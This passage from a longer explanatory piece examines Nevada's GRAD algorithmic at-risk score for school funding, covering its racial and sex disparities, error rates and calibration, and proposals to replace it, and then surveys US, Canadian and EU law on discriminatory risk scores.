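| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 22% |
| Two or more races | 18% |
| White | 9% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Boys | 24% |
| Girls | 17% |
| All pupils | 20% |

The data predate the removal of race and sex from the model, so they can't show how much difference that made. They also include English learners and pupils in special education, whose schools receive other money for them instead, so the table describes the score better than it describes the payments.

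One could read the gap as targeted help. If every designated pupil brought $3,000, then 100 Black pupils would bring their schools $138,000 and 100 white pupils would bring $27,000. The real amounts are lower because of the exclusions. Equalizing designation rates under a fixed total would move money away from schools with many Black pupils. That would be a strange remedy for discrimination if those pupils really are less likely to graduate.

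The gap can also look like lowered expectations for Black pupils. The state's software placed nearly half of them in the 20% of pupils least likely to graduate, and teachers who see the scores may expect less of them. Some pupils in Wisconsin felt that their labels had led people to expect less of them. In 2024 Nevada's software did not show parents the score, so they had no way to notice a mistake.

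Educate Nevada Now objected to the formula's goal, arguing that aiming only at graduation sets "a different and lower standard" for at-risk pupils than the state's aim of preparing everyone for college or a career. Schools had told the group that many pupils far behind in reading or maths did not count as at risk. The WestEd figures support the schools' account. Only 39% of pupils at the lowest level of the state English test, and 38% of those at the lowest level in maths, were in the lowest fifth of GRAD scores.

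Which reading fits better depends on how schools use the scores and whether the score correctly identifies the pupils who need help. Designated pupils are less likely to feel singled out if schools spend the money on classes and tutoring open to everyone, as Jason Goudie said they did in Clark County. The designation rates don't measure the score's accuracy.

### Whom the score misses

Because the designation brings money, the error rate to compare across groups is the false negative rate, the share of future non-graduates whom the score misses. The following table gives two invented sets of outcomes for 100 Black and 100 white pupils, both consistent with the designation rates that WestEd reported:

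| | Black, version A | White, version A | Black, version B | White, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated at risk | 46 | 9 | 46 | 9 |
| Will not graduate | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Will not graduate and designated | 24 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 60% | 50% | 20% |

In version A, the score mostly misses white pupils who need help. In version B, it misses half the Black pupils who need help, even though it designates five times as many Black pupils as white ones.

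To find out which version is closer to the truth, the state would have to link each pupil's designation to whether the pupil later graduated, and report the results by race and sex. It could already do this for older pupils, since those in ninth grade in October 2022 were due to graduate in 2026, but first graders from that year will not finish until 2034. The Nevada Department of Education's *June 12, 2025 State Board of Education Support Materials* (2025) include at-risk counts for districts and charter schools, and WestEd reported designation rates by group, but the state has apparently not published graduation outcomes for designated pupils.

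Even with those outcomes, the error rates would be hard to interpret if the money helped pupils graduate, because those pupils would count as false positives. If schools with many Black pupils used the money especially well, the score would seem to exaggerate Black pupils' risk.

### Does the same score mean the same risk?

Calibration would require pupils with the same GRAD score to graduate at the same rate, whatever their group. Nathaniel Budijono gave an assurance that a given score stands for the same probability everywhere. That describes how the software converts its estimates into scores, but it doesn't show that the estimates are equally accurate for every group. Suppose the model estimates a 30% risk of not graduating for 1,000 Black pupils and 1,000 white pupils. All 2,000 get the same score, even if 350 of the Black pupils and 250 of the white pupils fail to graduate. Wisconsin's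 scores had this kind of problem, which gave non-white pupils too little priority.

Checking calibration requires scores and outcomes for individual pupils, along with their race and sex. Infinite Campus has 30 years of pupil records, including many graduation outcomes. Budijono said the company had analysed the AUC for each grade and could supply the results. But even an AUC for each race would not show whether the scores were calibrated. Adding 20 points to every Black pupil's score would leave the AUC among Black pupils unchanged while moving many of them out of the lowest fifth.

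The same problem could arise between age groups. The company used separate models for elementary and high school pupils, so Mark Mathers asked how it made sure that it wasn't exaggerating the elementary pupils' risk relative to that of the high school pupils. Budijono described how the company trained the elementary model, but did not say whether the two models' estimates had proved equally accurate.

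Tanner and colleagues did not test calibration either. They argue that the score identifies pupils in need more precisely than a broad category such as foster care, but their argument assumes that the algorithm "accurately identifies a student's risk of not graduating". They found that 60% of designated pupils scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of other pupils. This is some evidence that the score identifies struggling pupils in general, but it is weaker than it looks because the score already uses earlier test results. It also doesn't show whether the score works equally well for each race.

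Removing sex from the model may also have made calibration slightly worse. If girls are more likely to graduate than boys with the same record, a score that leaves out sex will overstate girls' risk and understate boys'. Under a fixed quota, some money would then move from boys' schooling to girls'. According to Schaaf, the effect of sex was small, so this shift should be small too.

### The same pupil with a different sex or race

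The principal compared two children, but counterfactual fairness concerns whether the same girl would have been in the lowest fifth if she had been a boy. When the model still used sex as an input, Infinite Campus could have answered part of this question by changing the sex in her record and running the model again. This would have required access to the company's proprietary model, but not graduation outcomes or a causal theory. The result would have been the direct effect of sex in the formula, which is now zero.

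The full test also changes everything that her sex influenced. Suppose her teachers recorded two incidents of bad behaviour, but would have recorded four for a boy who behaved the same way. The model counts those incidents, so her score as a boy would probably have been lower, even if the model did not use sex as an input. Estimating this difference requires pupils' individual records and a causal model of behaviour, discipline, grades and attendance. No such causal model of Nevada's schools seems to be public, and the records alone could not show that one was correct.

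A score that passed the full test for race could take help away from pupils who need it. Suppose a Black pupil misses 20 days of school a year, 12 of them because housing discrimination has left his family without a stable home. A counterfactually fair score would treat him as if he had missed 8 days, and his school might lose the money to help with the other 12. Coston and her co-authors raised this objection about the girl who needed a tutor.

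Path-specific fairness could allow race to affect the score through housing but not through biased discipline. But in school funding, if staff report Black pupils more readily than white pupils for the same conduct, the Black pupils' records look riskier and their schools are more likely to receive money. Correcting for the bias would make the records more accurate but could reduce the schools' funding. The children may still be worse off overall with the biased records, because a suspension can do harm that a grant doesn't repair.

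### Pupils whom schools keep on track

Educate Nevada Now's letter also describes a pupil who had been homeless for a year and slept on couches in different houses. School administrators picked the pupil up to prevent absences. As a result, the pupil seemed on course to graduate and did not count as at risk. The group complained that the formula would not count such pupils until they failed.

A score based on risk without support would estimate what would happen if the administrators stopped coming. This would require records of the help each pupil received and outcomes for similar pupils who received none, but help such as a lift to school is unlikely to appear in any database. Beau Bennett, the education department's funding specialist, told the commission that GRAD scores would let the state track which kinds of help worked. But when a member asked for evidence that districts had used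 the system successfully, Charlie Kratsch, the founder of Infinite Campus, had none available.

Whole schools may have the same problem. The letter mentions one with about 2,000 pupils, of whom at least 1,300 came from families on public assistance. Only 45 pupils counted as at risk, whereas at the statewide rates roughly 300 of the 1,300 would have been counted. As at Mater Academy, it is unclear how far the school was losing funding because of its own success. Missing records could also explain part of the low count, since the letter says that many schools record behaviour in other software, and the GRAD score would miss those records.

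A similar doubt applies to the pupils who lose the designation from one year to the next. Of the 63,047 pupils who counted in 2022–23, 16,984 no longer did a year later because their GRAD scores had changed. Some of them may have improved because of extra help that they still needed. But there are other explanations:

- The model uses only the current and previous school years. A pupil who counts after an unusually bad year will often look better a year later, with or without help.
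- The designation depends on rank. A pupil can lose it without improving if other pupils do worse, and 19,055 pupils gained it through changes in their scores over the same period.

The figure of 16,984 therefore doesn't show how many pupils the formula penalized for succeeding. It also leaves out pupils like the homeless one, who were never counted in the first place.

Some evidence suggests that help from schools can change pupils' results. Nevada gives extra support to schools with its lowest rating, one star. WestEd compared Clark County schools just below the cut-off for that rating with schools just above it, and estimated that the support raised maths scores by 0.33 standard deviations overall and 0.20 among at-risk pupils. The estimate for at-risk pupils meets only a loose standard of statistical significance, and neither estimate measures the effect of at-risk funding. Still, if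 support raises test results, it probably raises GRAD scores too, and some schools will then lose funding.

### Plans to replace the score

On 22 March 2024, the funding commission voted to recommend that the legislature remove the fixed fifth from state law and let the State Board of Education decide every two years how many pupils should count. A larger share would bring in more pupils like those just above the line, but it would not change how the score ranks pupils, so any bias in the ranking would remain.

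The board can replace the score without a new law, and in 2025 a board subcommittee began looking for another measure. The subcommittee hoped to have a revised definition ready for fiscal year 2027, according to an agenda from the Nevada Department of Education (2025).

The main alternative is direct certification, which gives children free school meals automatically because their families already receive food aid, cash assistance or Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Educate Nevada Now proposed it in its 2024 letter. The group estimated that more than 133,000 pupils would probably qualify, not counting pupils whose schools already receive other extra money for them. WestEd's figures imply about 150,000.

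Direct certification is easy to explain, uses neither race nor sex, and does not cut a school's funding when a pupil's attendance improves. It also gives a steadier count. Washoe County's at-risk count fell by 36% in one year under the GRAD score, but would have fallen by 7% under direct certification. The racial gap would probably shrink but not disappear, because poverty rates also differ by race. Direct certification would also count more pupils, so with the same total funding, each would have brought in about $1,400 in fiscal 2025 instead of about $3,300.

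Kratsch, whose company sells the alternative, told the commission that direct certification through Medicaid was even less reliable than lunch eligibility. Paul Johnson pointed out that Kentucky, where every district uses Infinite Campus's software, still bases its at-risk funding on free meals.

In August 2025 the subcommittee considered four models that combined direct certification with test results, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025). The models would have selected between 10% and 20% of about 120,000 directly certified pupils, far fewer than the roughly 61,000 who counted under the GRAD score. Members also discussed automatically including all homeless and foster children, which would have covered the pupil who slept on couches.

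At a meeting in October, Angela Orr, who chaired the subcommittee, suggested counting directly certified pupils who were below grade level. The state's lawyer did not object to the approaches under discussion, according to the Nevada Department of Education's minutes. Another member, Annette Dawson Owens, asked the department to publish the data files, which would let outsiders check any new definition. Orr's proposal would revive part of the complaint about punishing success, because a school that raised a poor pupil to grade level would lose the money. It would also need another measure for grades without state tests.

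The full board approved the subcommittee's minutes in November 2025 but did not decide on the definition, according to the Nevada Department of Education's record of the meeting. The funding commission discussed WestEd's findings later that month. Members raised legal and ethical concerns about the algorithm's use of sex, according to the department's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025). They agreed to reconsider the fixed fifth and asked for ways to smooth yearly swings in funding.

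They also asked about a simpler index that would use fewer facts and be as accurate as the GRAD score. A public formula would be much easier to test for discrimination. But if its designers judged it by how closely it matched the GRAD score, it could reproduce the same group differences.

In February 2026 the commission supported letting a pupil qualify for more than one kind of extra funding, provided that the state increased funding. It left open the possibility of a discount where services overlap. In fiscal 2025, adding the full at-risk amount would have raised the extra funding for an English learner whose score was in the lowest fifth from about $4,200 to about $7,500. Letting pupils combine funding could matter more to many Hispanic pupils than changing the score.

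The fixed fifth was still in the law in May 2026. The Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) lists its removal as one of four possible subjects for the only bill the commission may request for the 2027 legislative session. The other three are enrolment counts, combined funding for pupils with several needs, and transport money for charter schools. *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that by November 2026 officials were proposing changes to protect districts with falling enrolment.

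## What the law counts as discrimination

Under US law, a claim that a risk score discriminates depends on whether the formula uses race or sex, why officials chose it and who is suing. The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include Nevada's schools and many state courts. Title IX, a separate law, covers sex discrimination in education.

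### When a formula uses race or sex

Judges review a government's use of personal characteristics at three levels of strictness, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, summarise from Supreme Court decisions:

| Level | Examples | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Race, national origin | The policy is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest |
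| Intermediate scrutiny | Sex, birth outside marriage | The policy is substantially related to an important interest |
| Rational basis | Age, disability | The policy has a rational connection to a legitimate interest |

Nevada's first-year score used both race and sex. Its use of race would have faced strict scrutiny, and it is hard to argue that race was a necessary input when the company has said it is only slightly predictive.

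The Nevada score's use of sex would have been easier to defend, but still difficult. In *Craig v. Boren*, the case about Oklahoma's beer law, the Supreme Court found the statistics too weak, although they showed that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. Nobody challenged the Nevada score in court before Infinite Campus removed these inputs. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a sentencing score may use sex. Loomis based his challenge on due process, and the Court declined to hear his case.

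### Proving intent

If a formula leaves out race and sex, someone who sues under the equal protection clause must prove that officials meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court established this in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which concerned a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, DC. Black applicants failed the test about four times as often as white applicants, but the Court held that disproportionate impact isn't enough by itself. A year later, in *Arlington Heights*, it allowed judges to infer intent from circumstances such as officials' statements or a sudden departure from normal procedure.

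Officials can know about a disparity without intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a preference for veterans in Massachusetts government jobs, although almost all veterans were men. To prove intent, the challenger had to show that officials chose the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. Under *Feeney*, Wisconsin's decision to keep using its dropout scores after learning that they were unfair would not prove intent.

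The closest precedent for a challenge based on ProPublica's findings is *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for 39 other factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed the study was sound but ruled against him 5–4 because the study did not show that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. A defendant who relied on the false positive rates from Broward County would face the same obstacle.

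### But-for causation

Many civil rights laws prohibit treating someone worse "because of" race or sex. Courts often interpret this as a but-for test, under which the protected attribute is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman who was attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause. Justice Neil Gorsuch applied similar reasoning to Title VI in 2023, but in a concurring opinion, which does not bind other courts.

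The government can also defend itself with a counterfactual. Under *Arlington Heights*, officials who acted partly from a discriminatory motive can still win by proving that they would have made the same decision without it.

The legal test resembles counterfactual fairness but changes much less about the person. In the earlier example, a man has five recorded arrests, two of which resulted from heavier policing of his racial group. One score is ten times his number of arrests. The other subtracts 20 points for members of his group to correct for the policing.

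| | Actual score | Race changed only in the court's file | Race changed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times his arrests | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Corrected score | 30 | 50 | 30 |

A court applying the but-for test would compare the first two columns and find that race changes the corrected score but not the uncorrected one. Counterfactual fairness compares the first column with the third, and by that test the uncorrected score fails and the corrected one passes. The corrected score, which supporters of counterfactual fairness would recommend, therefore carries the greater legal risk.

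The man could instead apply the but-for test to the police and argue that they would not have arrested him twice if he had been white. He would need evidence about the officers who made those two arrests, and a judge sentencing him years later is unlikely to have any.

### Disparate impact and *Sandoval*

Disparate impact law doesn't require proof of intent. Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies wrote regulations that also covered discriminatory effects. Under the Justice Department's version, recipients of its money could not use "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. Once a disparity was shown, the recipient could justify the policy, and investigators could ask whether an alternative would work as well with a smaller disparity.

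For a dropout score, this would have meant comparing the score with simpler options, such as Wisconsin's school-level model or Nevada's list of families on public assistance. A complaint about Nevada's score would also have needed the unpublished false negative rates for each race.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination and cannot sue under these regulations. The Court assumed without deciding that the regulations were valid. From then on, a defendant or parent with a disparate impact complaint about a score depended on a federal agency to pursue it.

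### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the Attorney General to start repealing the Title VI regulations. Agencies could withdraw those regulations because they had created them, although an executive order can't repeal a statute.

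The Department of Justice (2025) removed its rules on 10 December 2025, effective immediately and without a public comment period. It argued that the rules went beyond the statute and that fear of liability pushed institutions into racial balancing, which equal protection forbids. It also described its enforcement since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic".

The argument about racial balancing has some force for risk scores, because equalising error rates in Broward would have required a different threshold for each race. But institutions can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for example by dropping an input that adds little accuracy.

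The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) and the Department of Commerce made similar changes. The change that matters for Nevada came on 24 July 2026, in the U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026). In its announcement, the department complained that the old rules let demographic data alone prove a violation. This complaint omits the school's opportunity to justify the disparity, although the department says that earlier administrations had found schools guilty based on data alone.

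Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) report in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated* that the department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination. The office also has fewer staff. Walk (2026) found in the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* that it had closed 7 of its 12 regional branches and that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its lawyers. In November 2026 the two departments withdrew seven more civil rights guidance documents, including some on English learners and racial harassment (*Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*, The EDU Ledger, 2026).

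Group statistics still have a legal use. The Justice Department kept a rule that recipients of federal funds should have racial and ethnic data available, and it accepts that disparities can help prove intent to discriminate. State civil rights laws also remain in force. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (2026) describes a complaint that Denver schools disproportionately removed Black boys with disabilities from class. The federal investigation stalled after Trump took office, but state authorities found violations and ordered new training.

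Opponents object to the procedure as well as the policy. McClellan (2026), in *McClellan Letter to the Office of Civil Rights*, criticised the Education Department for allowing no public comment. Mitropoulos and Hildonen think this omission makes a legal challenge likely. No court appears to have ruled on either department's Title VI changes by early December 2026.

The most closely related lawsuit concerns lending. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 29 October to restore protections under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A victory would not bring back the Title VI rules, because the suit involves a different statute and agency.

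Employment law is also in dispute. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the federal employment agency interprets and applies them. This is an executive branch opinion, not a court ruling. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that workers can still bring disparate impact suits.

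### Corrections that use race

A state may be sued for removing the effect of biased policing from a score. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It rejected the idea that equal protection means something different for people of different races. Outside higher education, it identified only two interests that its precedents had accepted as compelling: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent dangers in prisons, such as a race riot.

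The Supreme Court has remained strict since then. In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, it struck down a voting map that the state had drawn to create a second majority-Black district. According to the official summary of the decision, the Constitution "almost never permits a State to discriminate on the basis of race".

A state defending the corrected score in the arrests example would probably have to show that a particular police force broke the law by targeting the man's group. Evidence that American policing is biased in general would not be specific enough. Even with that proof, the state would need to explain why everyone in the group gets the same 20 points, including people who never lived where that force patrols.

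The other side has two respectable arguments. The first is that equal protection requires the government to treat people in similar situations alike, and the correction does this if the relevant similarity is conduct. A man with five arrests under heavy policing and a man with three under ordinary policing have behaved equally badly, and only the corrected score treats them the same. The second is that *Students for Fair Admissions* allowed colleges to consider an applicant's own account of how race had affected his life, so by analogy a defendant might be allowed to show that particular arrests resulted from discrimination. The Supreme Court has not applied either argument to a risk score, and the first seems unlikely to persuade the current Court because the formula still assigns points by race.

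A legally safer approach is to use racial data to find a problem, then apply the same solution to everyone. If researchers found that drug arrests mostly reflected where police patrol, a state could drop them from all defendants' scores. It could also correct for the number of patrols on a person's street, which would help white and Black residents equally. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school, although the board had hoped it would increase diversity, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. But a neutral correction works only as well as its data on policing, and it can't correct for police treating people on the same street differently because of race.

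### What scholars propose

Before *Students for Fair Admissions*, Alice Xiang had already warned in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that courts might accept biased algorithms while prohibiting the methods for correcting them. Most of these methods use protected attributes, and judges prefer decisions that ignore those attributes. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed shielding some algorithms from disparate impact claims if they avoided protected attributes and close proxies, but it dropped the provision from the final rule in 2020.

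Xiang thinks causal inference can connect the two fields. Civil rights laws already define discrimination in causal terms, as decisions made "because of" a protected attribute. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court also held that liability for disparate impact requires a causal link between a policy and a disparity. Xiang would allow an algorithm to use race if the purpose is to cancel race's causal influence on the data. She distinguishes this from uses of race that widen the differences in how groups are treated.

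However, the shared vocabulary hides some differences. *Inclusive Communities* requires a causal link between the defendant's policy and the disparity, partly to protect defendants from blame for disparities they didn't create. Counterfactual fairness includes the influence of race throughout a person's life, even where the court or school using the score isn't responsible for it. Causal methods could help a judge separate the policy's effects from these wider influences. But *Students for Fair Admissions* makes it harder to argue that a good purpose excuses a racial classification, so Xiang's proposal would probably need a change in the law.

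Nguyen and colleagues instead try to match existing law to three technical ideas of fairness for recidivism scores. They link due process to procedural fairness, which they define as leaving an attribute out of the inputs. They link equal protection to group fairness, meaning equal results across groups, and to individual fairness, meaning similar results for similar people. In specific statutes and regulations, they found rules on inputs and group fairness but none on individual fairness. California, for instance, requires information on pretrial tools' accuracy by race, gender and type of offence.

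The link between group fairness and equal protection is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues rely on the statement in *Washington v. Davis* that disproportionate impact is "not irrelevant", by which the Court meant that a disparity can be evidence of intent. The Court did not require equal results.

They find agreement that recidivism scores should leave out race and national origin, but not on sex or age:

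- **Sex:** New Jersey prohibits pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender, while Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted its use in COMPAS.
- **Age:** New York requires sex offender assessments to consider the offender's age at the first sex offence. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal court in the same state let an expert, Cynthia Rudin, inspect COMPAS data for people who say that it punishes juvenile offenders for their youth.
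- **Both:** Pennsylvania and California have regulations that list sex and age as risk factors, while comparable regulations in Illinois and Oregon include neither.

The judge in *Flores* decided only what evidence one side could see, so Nguyen and colleagues go too far in interpreting the decision as implicit opposition to using age.

The researchers propose treating scrutiny as a continuous scale with three thresholds. An attribute above the first threshold should be left out of the inputs. Above the second, groups should also get equal results, and above the third, a comparison of two people should ignore the attribute. Race might pass all three thresholds and age none. The researchers say they have not validated this order, and no court has adopted it. They suggest surveying the public and court officials, which could show what people consider fair but not what the Constitution requires.

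The framework does not accommodate counterfactual fairness, and judges may not welcome it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which judges ignored counterfactual explanations of risk scores because they saw their job as deciding real cases, not hypothetical ones.

### Canada and the European Union

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner successfully challenged risk scores without proving intent or a disparity. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, objected to five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess him. Researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled 7–2 that the service had broken this duty because it had known for years that the tools might work less well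 for Indigenous prisoners and had not checked.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims, including one for equality, because he had not shown that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The Court did not ban the tools, but its decision puts the burden of checking a score on the institution that uses it and has the records, not on the prisoner. A similar duty in Nevada would require the state to find out whether a GRAD score indicates the same risk for every group.

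The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also regulates the institutions that make and use these systems. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A sentencing score that supports a judge's own assessment of documented facts would probably fall outside the ban, but would count as high-risk. So would systems that decide admissions, grade pupils or determine what level of education someone can get. A score that only divides money between schools fits these educational categories less clearly.

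Makers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. People can ask for an explanation of how such a system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them. The Act doesn't specify whether a system must meet a standard of calibration, equal error rates or a causal test. It allows developers, under strict safeguards, to process data on race when necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act is therefore more open to corrections than current US law, though it doesn't clearly permit a formula that adds or subtracts points for each defendant's race.

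These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as justice and education. The Act set a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use.
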